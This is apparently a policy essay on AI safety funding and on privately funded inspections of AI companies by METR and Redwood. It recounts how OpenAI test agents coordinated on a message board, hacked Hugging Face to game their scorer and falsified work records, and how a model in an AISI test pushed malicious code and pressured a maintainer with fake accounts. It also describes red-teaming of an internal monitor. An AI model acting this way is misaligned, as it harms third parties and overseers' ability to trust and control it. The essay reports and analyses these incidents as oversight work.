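| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | Estimate |
| Four smaller funds | 7 | 33 | Mostly estimates |
| Total | 566 | 1,852 | |

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's figure is the most reliable, because the fund has published a list of 115 recommended grants worth $63.13 million. Coefficient's public grant database omits some large grants, including $160 million for an organisation called Resolution. Manifund's figure of $409 million for 2025 is the sum of two funds in that database, one of which covers catastrophic risks in general. Coefficient itself puts its 2025 commitments to technical safety, security and field-building (mainly training people and starting organisations) at $351 million.

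The $1 billion estimate for Coefficient's AI safety funding in 2026 is probably too high. Manifund could trace only about $527 million in grants by 1 November. Coefficient expects to give away $2 billion this year across all its causes, about half of it to global health charities that GiveWell recommends, according to The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. AI safety must share the remaining $1 billion or so with other causes, including farm animals, housing and scientific research.

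The OpenAI Foundation's figure is even weaker. In June it said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience, but it had published no list of them by 1 November. The programme also covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba runs it. The foundation has publicly named only three people who work on it.

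Estimates can also change a lot within months. An earlier edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* estimated about $350 million for 2026 by doubling half a year's growth in a running total on Longview's website. The November edition put the figure at $200 million. The $150 million difference is more than twice what the Survival and Flourishing Fund will give all year.

The total shows little beyond the scale of the giving. It counts some money twice, because some of these funds give to each other, and it leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety research.

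### Compared with the public institutes

Britain's AI Security Institute and the United States' Center for AI Standards and Innovation are public bodies that test advanced AI models. In 2024 Congress set aside up to $10 million for the American center, while Coefficient's technical safety team alone gave out more than four times that amount. In 2023 the British government put £100 million, or about $125 million, into the taskforce that became its institute.

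Those were start-up sums, and both budgets have changed since. But Britain's would have to be about 15 times its start-up sum to match the donors' expected total for 2026. The gap in spending on testing alone must be much smaller, because donors also pay for university research, training, journalism and policy work.

Some private money complements government programmes by helping to fund them. The British institute's Alignment Project, a pooled research fund of over £27 million, has backing from Schmidt Sciences, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. Nobody has published how much each donor gave.

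### Paying before governments are ready

Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, gave the main argument for this giving in an interview with Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. He called AI safeguards a natural job for philanthropy because "it's not something where government is going to move as fast". He said companies have the knowledge to move quickly, but "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves".

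Berger's argument depends on the idea of a public good, which benefits people whether or not they pay for it. If a researcher finds a reliable way to detect deception in an AI model, every company and government can use it, so none of them has much reason to pay for all of it. Berger sees room for donors to "fund these public goods before the government is ready to regulate" while also building technical expertise. Regulators could later hire the people whom donors had trained.

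Tuna adds in Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* that donors can move first partly because they face fewer constraints than governments, which have to justify their decisions to voters, and businesses, which answer to shareholders. She also sees strong commercial incentives to make AI more capable and no comparable incentive to make it safe. Coefficient's AI grants therefore pay for tests of dangerous abilities, technical and policy safeguards, and training.

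The nuclear case supports the argument about expertise. Carnegie paid for Ashton Carter's research before Congress wanted it, and Carter later ran the resulting programme at the Pentagon. AI safety researchers have other possible employers, though. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google hired staff away from EleutherAI, a non-profit AI laboratory, at three or four times their previous pay. Coefficient says that MATS alumni make up a meaningful part of the safety staff at some of the biggest companies and at government institutes. Donors are therefore partly paying to train people for companies that could easily afford to train them.

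Berger also said that government institutes have had trouble keeping staff. Training more people will not solve this if the institutes cannot match what companies pay, and only governments can raise those salaries.

Berger describes bridge funding, in which philanthropy pays until governments take over, but he did not name a government that had agreed to do so. The gap he describes has started to close in Europe. Founders Pledge, another funder, expected the EU's AI Office to become, on 2 August 2026, the first regulator with binding enforcement powers over the most advanced AI.

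### Would anyone else have paid?

Berger told Smith that organisations like Redwood Research "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". Redwood is a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems that may not be trustworthy. Coefficient gave it a grant of about $36.6 million in November 2025. In July 2026 a group of AI agents broke out of a test environment at OpenAI and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Redwood was one of two outside organisations that OpenAI brought in to investigate.

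He has a stake in that answer, but it is probably right about the early years. Coefficient funded this work when hardly any other donor would and before any government had an institute for it. A company might have hired the same researchers, but then they would not have been independent of it.

The claim is less certain for a new grant in 2026. The field has more than a dozen funders, so a researcher whom Coefficient rejects can often apply elsewhere, and some of its grants may only replace money another donor would have given. Staff time may also be a tighter limit than money. Berger warned in his March letter that AI giving might not rise dramatically this year, because staff need far more time per dollar to help start a new organisation than to give more to an existing one.

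Coefficient's AI safety grants probably left less money for causes like malaria, because Coefficient tries to spread its budget so that an extra dollar does about as much good in one cause as in any other. The Treasury also bears some of the cost through tax relief. In the Asterisk discussion *What should we do about all this AI money?*, Berger said that the effective subsidy for a donor in the top tax bracket can approach two to one.

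### The largest funder's share

Coefficient's share of the total is its own giving divided by everyone's:

2025: $409 million ÷ $566 million = 72 percent

2026: $1,000 million ÷ $1,852 million = 54 percent

If Coefficient gives only $700 million to AI safety in 2026, its share falls to 45 percent. Moskovitz is also paying for almost half of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round ($29 million) and about $5 million of Lightcone Commons' first round. Adding these to the $1 billion would raise the share to about 56 percent, although some of Coefficient's money comes from other donors.

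Coefficient provides a larger share of the funding for AI safety than MacArthur did for the nuclear field, which was about a third. If Coefficient stopped giving, the other funders would have to more than double their spending to replace that money.

Funders other than Coefficient are growing quickly. If Coefficient left, the others in the table would still give $852 million in 2026, more than the whole field received in 2025. The nuclear field was in a much worse position when MacArthur left, because its total funding was already falling. But $250 million of the $852 million comes from the OpenAI Foundation, and few other newcomers have arrived. According to the bulletin, the other large funders have all been in the field for a long time.

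Some grantees have several funders. FAR.AI, a research non-profit, secured more than $30 million in 2025 from backers that included Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). The Astralis Foundation, which funds work in Europe and Asia, pools money from more than a dozen donors, none of them dominant.

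Funders can also involve more people in grant decisions, even when the money comes from a few donors. Twelve part-time recommenders advised the Survival and Flourishing Fund on its main 2026 round, and about 40 other people can each approve quick grants from a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000. This makes one person's misjudgement less likely to shut out a good project, but it would not help if Tallinn and Moskovitz both stopped giving.

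### The $370 billion projection

The field may soon have far more money than this. Ransohoff (2026), in *The third wave of American philanthropy*, argued that hundreds of billions of dollars from AI companies would soon be available to give away. Nan Ransohoff, who works at the payments company Stripe, put the total at roughly $370 billion. It rests on these assumptions:

- The OpenAI Foundation's 26 percent stake in OpenAI is worth about $220 billion.
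- Anthropic's seven co-founders keep their pledge to give away 80 percent of their wealth, and its employees use the company's generous scheme for matching donations. Together they account for the other $150 billion or so.
- Donors give away 10 percent of these assets each year.

Annual giving is then the assets multiplied by the payout rate:

$370 billion × 10 percent = $37 billion a year

Berger rounds this up to $40 billion and compares it with four or five Gates Foundations, but that is still less than a tenth of all American giving. He thinks the estimate is reasonable but highly uncertain, because it depends on the value of two companies.

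How quickly donors will give is at least as doubtful. Rob Reich, a Stanford political theorist who took part in the Asterisk discussion, said that even wealthy Americans have tended to give only about 1 to 1.5 percent a year. New donors can also claim tax relief immediately by putting money in a donor-advised fund, an investment account for future gifts with no spending deadline. Reich accepts that people who expect AI to transform the world soon have a strong reason to spend faster.

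The table shows what happens to annual giving, in billions of dollars, if valuations double or halve.

| Payout rate | Valuations double ($740 billion) | As projected ($370 billion) | Valuations halve ($185 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 percent | 11.1 | 5.6 | 2.8 |
| 5 percent | 37.0 | 18.5 | 9.3 |
| 10 percent | 74.0 | 37.0 | 18.5 |

If valuations halved and the payout rate stayed as projected, giving would fall by $18.5 billion a year. If the payout rate instead fell from 10 to 1.5 percent, giving would fall by about $31 billion. The OpenAI Foundation plans to give at least $1 billion in 2026, and $1 billion is less than half a percent of its $220 billion stake. It has only just begun making grants on this scale, but at that pace it would not give most of its share of the projected $37 billion a year. Berger thinks it will eventually become a private foundation, which would have to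 pay out about 5 percent a year.

Most of the new money will go to other causes, but 5 percent of the $37 billion would be $1.85 billion, enough to double this year's AI safety funding to $3.7 billion. If valuations then halved and the older donors kept giving as before, funding would fall by a quarter to about $2.8 billion, and organisations that had hired for the higher figure would have to lay people off.

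### AI shares in December 2026

Only one of the two companies in the projection has gone public. Anthropic listed on 19 November at $83 a share, which valued it at $1.5 trillion, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly prices its IPO at $83 per share*. Its offering and a private placement raised $119.5 billion, over 60 times what donors will give to AI safety this year. OpenAI had not listed by late November, though investors were watching for a possible offering, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Shares Plunge Over 9% After Record IPO Debut* (2026).

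Figures for the OpenAI Foundation's wealth are therefore still estimates that aren't based on a market price. In January, The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) put its assets at about $130 billion, $90 billion less than Ransohoff estimated four months later.

Anthropic's shares have already swung widely. They fell to $75.61 during trading on 24 November (Faridi, *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*, 2026) and reached a record $123.18 on 3 December (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise*, 2026). If the number of shares stayed the same, the company's value rose from about $1.4 trillion to $2.2 trillion in nine days.

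Other AI shares fell for much of the autumn. Nvidia lost 47.5 percent of its value between 6 October and 20 November, according to *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (Bomey, 2026), so it is realistic to plan for shares losing half their value. The Nasdaq fell 17.9 percent over the same period. Yet Anthropic's shares rose 17 percent on their first day of trading, when the Dow Jones fell 1,101 points, according to *AI stocks are selling off after Anthropic’s record IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Donors therefore depend on how particular companies perform as well as on how the industry does.

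The older money is less exposed, but not completely separate. Coefficient's main fortune came from Facebook, and shares in its parent company, Meta, also fell in the November sell-off. Astralis is the clearest exception, because it refuses money from major AI companies and their employees. Donors who hold AI shares also have a conflict of interest, so Coefficient and Good Ventures (Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation) by default give away their stakes in the AI companies they invest in.

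The Next Web argues that a fall in AI shares would cut the budget for scrutinising AI just as the need for scrutiny grew. Whether this is right depends on why shares fell. If investors lost confidence because AI had stopped improving, the danger would probably shrink along with the budget. If shares fell after a serious accident, or because too many companies were competing to sell equally powerful systems, the need would be just as great but there would be less money to meet it. Conversely, donors have the most to give when AI companies are growing fastest.

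Donors could protect the field by selling shares while prices are high and committing the money to several years of grants. Many of the new donors may have to wait. *Anthropic Just Rallied 34% in a Week* (Moadel, 2026) reports that Anthropic's lock-ups, which stop insiders from selling for a time after a listing, have not yet expired.

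## Privately funded inspection of AI companies

Some AI safety donations pay for people to inspect AI companies from the inside. Unlike the researchers who exposed Volkswagen's diesel emissions cheating, these inspectors need the companies' consent, because outsiders cannot otherwise test unreleased models or see how a developer monitors its own systems. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to several inspections that no law required. Both companies kept some control over what the inspectors could publish.

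### What the evaluators do

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is probably the best-known third-party evaluator, an organisation that tests AI systems or reviews safety claims independently of the developer. It is a non-profit that studies whether companies are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own. Its early work measured what agents could do on a computer. METR's *Why donate?* reports that the length of tasks agents could complete had doubled about every seven months for six years. METR now also investigates incidents, reviews companies' risk reports and studies whether anybody could detect and contain an agent that did something no human intended.

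In early 2026, METR piloted this kind of inspection with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The pilot, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), assessed the danger from the AI agents that these companies use for their own work. METR documented dozens of incidents of misbehaviour across the major companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

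Redwood Research supplied a researcher for each of two METR inspections later that year. Apollo Research, another evaluator, is known for testing whether AI models deceive their users and developers.

### Who pays them

Donations provide most of METR's funding. Its first large sum came through the Audacious Project, a funding programme based at the conference organisation TED. METR also acknowledges support from the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, the Astralis Foundation, pooled funds such as Longview Philanthropy's, and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. Some of its money is public. Britain's AI Security Institute supports it, and the European Union's AI Office pays it for technical advice, a small part of its income. Redwood relies heavily on one donor, Coefficient Giving.

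METR has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations made or directed by employees of the leading ones. In an earlier fundraising appeal, METR's founder, Beth Barnes, described a looser rule under which METR would take money from individual employees who were not senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts stayed below half of its funding. The stricter rule could cost METR a lot of money, because staff at Anthropic and OpenAI may soon be among the richest potential donors to AI safety.

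The companies still give METR free use of their models, and METR could not do much testing without it. METR also uses the models for its own research and engineering, so losing access would harm that work as well as its inspections.

Personal connections are harder to regulate than money. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI company employees, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those companies' employees. Gyges notes that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside. The comparison is fair, but few people understand advanced AI well enough to inspect it, and most of them know each other, so a rule as strict as the accountants' would probably leave METR with too few inspectors.

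Apollo Research argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators should be paid fairly for their work and that the field should model itself on larger, established industries. Financial auditing is the obvious example, since companies pay the firms that audit them.

### Three inspections and their terms

The table compares three inspections from the summer and autumn of 2026.

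| | Hugging Face breach (OpenAI) | August risk report (Anthropic) | Internal monitoring (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors | Two from METR, one from Redwood | Three from METR | One from METR, one from Redwood |
| Time | Six days on site between 29 July and 16 August | A light review of one document | Three weeks, from 21 July to 11 August |
| Access | About 1,300 records of agents' work and more than 70,000 of their messages and files | The internal version of the report | Internal code and documents, the monitor's instructions, and about a dozen staff |
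| Company's control over publication | Could redact non-public information, apart from the general scope and terms | Could redact any part or veto the whole review | Redacted some technical details |
| Date of publication | 26 August | 20 October | 22 October |

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well AI can exploit flaws in software. It launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to isolate them from one another. Some tasks were impossible because the test's designers had not realised that certain flaws could not be exploited. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, noticed that other agents were running at the same time and set up a shared message board. Hundreds of them then hacked Hugging Face. OpenAI did not find out until a week later, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked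 Hugging Face* (2026).

OpenAI first planned to admit the inspectors for two days. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt explain in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that OpenAI invited them back twice, first to answer their questions about how it had assembled its data, and then to supply more complete data after they said some was missing. OpenAI deserves credit for this, since the inspectors got much better evidence than they would have under the original plan. The inspectors took no payment, but they used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models, which was probably worth more than their time.

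Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and that about 700 of these had joined the attack. The Decoder had summarised OpenAI's initial report as saying that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the test, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it into passing them. Hiding the answers more carefully would not stop agents that were trying to manipulate the scorer.

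The amount of evidence was a serious problem. To read all the messages and files on site, three people would each have had to get through almost 3,900 a day for six days, before opening any of the 1,300 records of agents' work. The inspectors left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. In about 7 percent of the work records that the inspectors evaluated, agents had falsified part of the account of what they had done, although only on a small scale.

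OpenAI also decided which dates the inspectors could cover, and the agreed scope excluded earlier incidents during training, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's internal investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat. The inspectors could therefore explain much about what the agents did but could not assess whether OpenAI had fixed the problem. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* covers more of these subjects, and the company had outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, check its main findings. Wijk and colleagues did not see that report before it came out, so their work does not confirm it.

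The inspectors published under fairly restrictive terms, which they described openly. Their private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the inspectors paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also commented on structure, emphasis and tone, and the inspectors made changes in response. They stated that OpenAI had made no other redactions important to their conclusions, except where noted.

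They also acknowledged in a footnote that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders to investigate the next serious incident, and that this "impacted judgment calls" during drafting and redaction. They stood by their substantive conclusions. I take the footnote as evidence of their honesty, but it also shows the main weakness of voluntary access, which is that investigators have to worry about being invited back, as the NTSB did not when it investigated Boeing's door plug.

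The investigation reached public officials on 30 September, when METR's president described the incident to a Senate subcommittee in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026). METR has also urged companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst of them, or at least review the company's own investigation.

### Anthropic's risk report

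Anthropic publishes reports on the risks of its own models. In August 2026 it claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model acts on goals its makers did not intend, was low as of July.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes gave their best guess that Anthropic was right that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that the assessment's methods would detect a higher risk. If the risk is low because the models cannot yet do enough damage, it could rise with the next model.

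Anthropic had also left some examples out of the public version of its report. After reading them in the internal version, METR thought that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review therefore gave the public a warning that it could not have got from the published report, although readers cannot examine the examples themselves.

Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review, but the review was published with only minor changes and no redactions. But the inspection was very narrow, because METR read only one document and did not test Anthropic's claims against its systems.

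In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed outside evaluators with lasting access like an employee's. On 15 October the company announced that six METR employees were working in its offices with company equipment and internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic kept the power to require some redactions. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that access was not enough, because evaluators also need expertise and tests that others can repeat.

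On 5 November METR published two assessments based on much deeper access. They examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which could make AI improve faster than people could check it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

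This time the public saw much less of the evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could freely share its overall conclusions about risk, and it could also disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Anthropic said the redacted information could help other AI developers move faster.

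Protecting trade secrets is a reasonable concern, and regulators do it too. FDA inspectors see a great deal of confidential information in drug factories and do not publish it. But the FDA can act on what it learns, by blocking a drug or going to court, so the public benefits from the inspection without seeing the evidence. METR influences companies mainly by publishing, so when a company redacts the evidence, METR can only ask the public to trust its judgement.

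Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges objects that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it, and that METR has too few staff for the job. Gyges is right about authority, because a bank supervisor works for an agency that can penalise the bank, and the bank cannot tell the supervisor to leave. But Gyges goes too far in suggesting that the arrangement looks like an attempt to evade oversight. In its reviews, METR has contradicted or qualified Anthropic's claims several times, which it could not have done without access.

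Companies sometimes revise their claims after a review. In May, METR (2026) published its original review of part of Anthropic's February report, along with an updated one. METR expected Anthropic to change the public version of the report as the updated review described, but Anthropic was free not to.

### OpenAI's monitoring system

OpenAI uses an AI model to monitor its internal agents and flag signs of misalignment for people to review. For *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) spent three weeks red-teaming this system, meaning they played the attacker to find its weaknesses. They worked on OpenAI's devices, which could not leave the premises, and had an escort on site. They had much deeper access than METR had for its October review of Anthropic.

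The inspectors found several gaps in the monitoring, at least one of which OpenAI's staff had already spotted. The company told them that it had since fixed every flaw that affected its live safeguards. It also widened its monitoring, which, according to its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), now covers every evaluation and every reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) for models at least as capable as its GPT-6 Astra.

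Constantin (2026) reports in *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* that METR and Redwood had not evaluated the fixes. They had examined the system only as it stood on or before 21 July, so their findings do not cover changes already under way then. California's regulator could retest Volkswagen's recalled cars itself, but nobody outside OpenAI has retested its monitoring, and METR would need another invitation to do so.

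The inspectors gave OpenAI a private 61-page report, and the public account appeared ten weeks after the inspection ended. Some delay made sense, and OpenAI was right to withhold technical details, because publishing unfixed security flaws would help attackers. But the delay also meant that the company chose when the public would learn that its monitoring had gaps.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

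On 9 October, thirteen days before that account appeared, OpenAI announced that it had fired safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides of the dispute in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

OpenAI said it fired the three for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and it said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

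The three researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

It is unclear from these accounts who is right. OpenAI had legitimate secrets to protect, and a company that admits outside inspectors needs employees to follow its rules about what to share with them. OpenAI also let METR publish a critical report less than two weeks later, which fits its claim that the dismissals were not about criticism. But the same facts are also consistent with OpenAI accepting criticism it had the chance to edit while punishing conversations it did not control.

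Even if OpenAI dismissed the three for good reasons, employees who think a badly judged conversation with METR could get them fired will say less, which weakens voluntary inspection. Rein and Kaufman relied on interviews with about a dozen employees, and Wijk and colleagues thanked OpenAI's staff for answering questions during an unusually busy period. An inspector with a legal right to records would lose less when staff became cautious, but METR cannot demand documents and depends on staff being willing to tell it what to ask for.

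The company could reduce this problem by publishing clear rules on what employees may tell an evaluator and letting an outsider hear appeals. But these protections would also be voluntary, and the company could withdraw them.

### Britain's public tester

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the British government's science ministry, tests advanced models before release. On 2 December 2026, AISI used results from this testing to warn in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor were weakening.

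AISI has no general legal right to enter an AI company or to demand a model, so, like METR, it depends on agreements with the companies. As a government body, it has some informal advantages, because companies want good relations with ministers and know that Parliament could pass a law if cooperation broke down. But the threat of legislation is weaker when the company has its headquarters in the United States, as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

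AISI is more accountable than private evaluators, however. Ministers set its budget, and members of Parliament can question them about its work. This matters because testing can go wrong. In an AISI test in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI had left internet access on and cyber safeguards off. It said no harm resulted, and later published its own inquiry, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). If a private evaluator had made a similar mistake, the people affected could have complained to its board or perhaps sued, but they would have had no elected representative with power over it.

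Public status therefore makes an evaluator more accountable but does not give it access. A legal mandate would give a private evaluator access, but not the accountability that comes with public status.

### The American position

The United States has used compulsion against AI companies but has not set up regular inspection. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine the most advanced models up to 30 days before release, and stated that it created no licensing requirement. Yet on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), published by Lawfare, a website about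 law and national security, calls the result a licensing system in practice.

The power to take a product off the market finally made Volkswagen act. But Volkswagen knew which emissions limit it had to meet, and the agencies published their notices of violation. In early November the Trump administration was still refusing to release information about its AI testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). The government has more power than METR over an AI company but has explained much less about how it reaches its judgements.

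AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump on 29 September. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

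Under those deadlines, the companies will choose their auditors a month before they have to know what standards the auditors should apply. This could leave a strict auditor with no rules to enforce, or let a lenient one help shape them. The deadlines still provide a test of the accord, since anyone can see in January whether the six companies have named auditors.

A deeper difficulty is that nobody has agreed how to audit an AI company for the risk of losing control. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on the Hugging Face investigation, argued in a personal capacity four days before the signing that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI would try to undermine human control (*Evidence about risk should be transparent*, 2026). Companies report results on alignment tests, but training may simply have taught their models to do well on those tests. Nor do companies make standardised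 claims that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute, and AI auditors have no equivalent of the bank statements that financial auditors use to check a company's cash.

Cotra proposes that companies publish the evidence so that many researchers can argue over it, instead of relying on an auditor's private judgement. The November redactions show that current practice is far from this.

### Who should pay the inspectors?

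Donors currently fund METR and Redwood, so a company under inspection cannot cut its inspector's budget. METR could call Anthropic's evidence inadequate without losing a client. But donors cannot buy inspectors access to a company, so inspectors still have a reason to stay on good terms with it. Donors may also stop giving, as MacArthur did in the nuclear field, while inspection has to continue for as long as companies keep building more powerful models. METR bans gifts from AI company employees but can still accept money from other donors whose wealth depends on the industry.

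Having the companies pay for audits, which the accord seems to expect, would solve the problem of scale. Six of the world's richest companies can easily afford auditors, and their contracts would give the auditors a reason to be on site. Under its present rules, METR could not do this work for a fee. The danger is that companies will choose auditors who tell them what they want to hear.

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay their own environmental auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, found that these auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. In a two-year experiment on a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had other people repeat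 some of the measurements. The auditors' reports became more truthful, and the factories reduced their pollution.

The result supports separating the choice of auditor from payment, so that a factory could fund the pool without being able to reward a particular auditor. It does not carry over perfectly to AI. The researchers could check an auditor's honesty by measuring the same chimney again, but there is not yet a similar way to check an auditor's judgment that the risk from misalignment is low. Checks would work better for simpler questions, such as whether a company's monitoring covers the systems it says it covers.

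Government funding has the strongest claim to legitimacy, because a public inspector answers to elected officials. It also gives an inspector the best chance of getting legal powers. But governments struggle to match AI companies' salaries, and they can cut budgets for reasons unrelated to the quality of the work. A government may also go easy on companies it sees as important in competition with other countries, or use its inspectors to favour some companies over others. It would help to publish the standards and the reasons for decisions, as the FDA and NTSB often do.

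A government could avoid some of these weaknesses by charging AI companies a compulsory fee, using it to hire examiners or non-profit evaluators, and deciding which evaluator inspects which company. Evaluators would then not depend on companies to invite them back. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises American national banks, already employs its own examiners and pays for them mainly with fees from the banks. Donors could complement such regulation by paying for things the fee did not cover, such as research on better methods and independent checks on the examiners.

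The accord does not do this, since the companies joined voluntarily and will hire the auditors themselves. The government could still move it in that direction by publishing the auditors' names, requiring companies to change auditors regularly, and letting auditors report serious problems to officials without the company's permission.

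## Does private provision delay public action?

Donors who pay for inspections of AI companies generally hope that governments will do more later, but their funding could have the opposite effect. A finance ministry may cut spending on work that somebody else is paying for. A private organisation may hire the people a public agency needs, and voters and officials may stop asking for a law once a problem seems to be under control. Economists have mostly measured the effect on government spending, usually in health. There is less evidence on staffing and political will, but it bears more directly on AI.

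### When donors give, what do governments cut?

Lu, Schneider and colleagues (2010), in *Public financing of health in developing countries*, compared 111 countries between 1995 and 2006. In simplified form, their equation was:

*S* = *a* × *G* + *b* × *N* + other factors + country effect

*S* is the government's health spending from its own revenue, *G* is health aid to the government, and *N* is health aid to non-governmental organisations (NGOs), all as shares of national income. The country effect removes lasting differences between countries. If *a* is −0.46, each extra dollar of aid to the government is associated with a 46-cent cut in its own health spending.

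Estimates of how much governments cut their own health spending for each dollar they received ranged from $0.43 to $1.14. The smaller estimates describe the immediate effect, and the larger ones account for how one year's budget affects the next. If governments cut 43 cents per dollar, a donor has to give about $1.75 to raise total public spending on health by $1 (1 ÷ (1 − 0.43) ≈ 1.75). If they cut a dollar or more, total spending does not rise.

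Aid to NGOs had the opposite effect, with governments spending between $0.58 and $1.72 more of their own money for each dollar the NGOs received. Lu and colleagues could not explain the increase, so relying on a benefit that large would be unwise.

The study's data were poor. More than a third of the government spending figures in the WHO's dataset were missing, so the researchers had to estimate them. The WHO's figures also agreed only loosely with the International Monetary Fund's, with a correlation of 0.65, but the study's results were very similar with either dataset. The Gates Foundation paid for the study but had no role in the analysis.

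In May 2012 Batniji and Bendavid, two Stanford researchers, published a rebuttal that blamed Lu and colleagues' result on outliers and questionable data. They withdrew it the following month, explaining in *Retraction* (2012) that they had mistakenly reported a regression without country effects and that the correct version gave results similar to Lu's. Other critics did not retract their objections. David Roodman, who later reanalysed the hookworm data, published his doubts in *The Lancet* in 2012, and the economist Nicolas Van de Sijpe argued that the data did not properly separate aid that passes through a government's budget from aid that does not. In reply, Dieleman, Graves and Hanlon added 23 countries and four more years of data in *The fungibility of health aid* and still found substantial displacement.

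### A donor arrives and leaves

These estimates all assume that a fall in aid has the opposite effect of an equal rise. Dieleman and Hanlon (2013) estimated the two effects separately in *Measuring the displacement and replacement of government health expenditure*, using 16 years of data from 119 countries. When aid to a government rose by $1, its own health spending fell by $0.62, with a 90 percent confidence interval of $0.15 to $1.09. When aid fell by $1, the effect on the government's own health spending could not be distinguished from zero, with an interval from a cut of $0.67 to an increase of $1.17.

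Suppose a government spends $100 million a year on health, and a donor gives it $10 million a year and later stops. The table applies these estimates to this case, in millions of dollars. The last row uses the central estimate from the row above and assumes the government replaces nothing. Its range comes from the two ends of the interval for cuts.

| Stage | Donor | Government's own spending | Total |
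|---|---|---|---|
| Before the donor arrives | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| While the donor pays | 10 | 93.8 (89.1 to 98.5) | 103.8 (99.1 to 108.5) |
| After the donor leaves | 0 | 93.8 (87.1 to 105.5) | 93.8 (87.1 to 105.5) |

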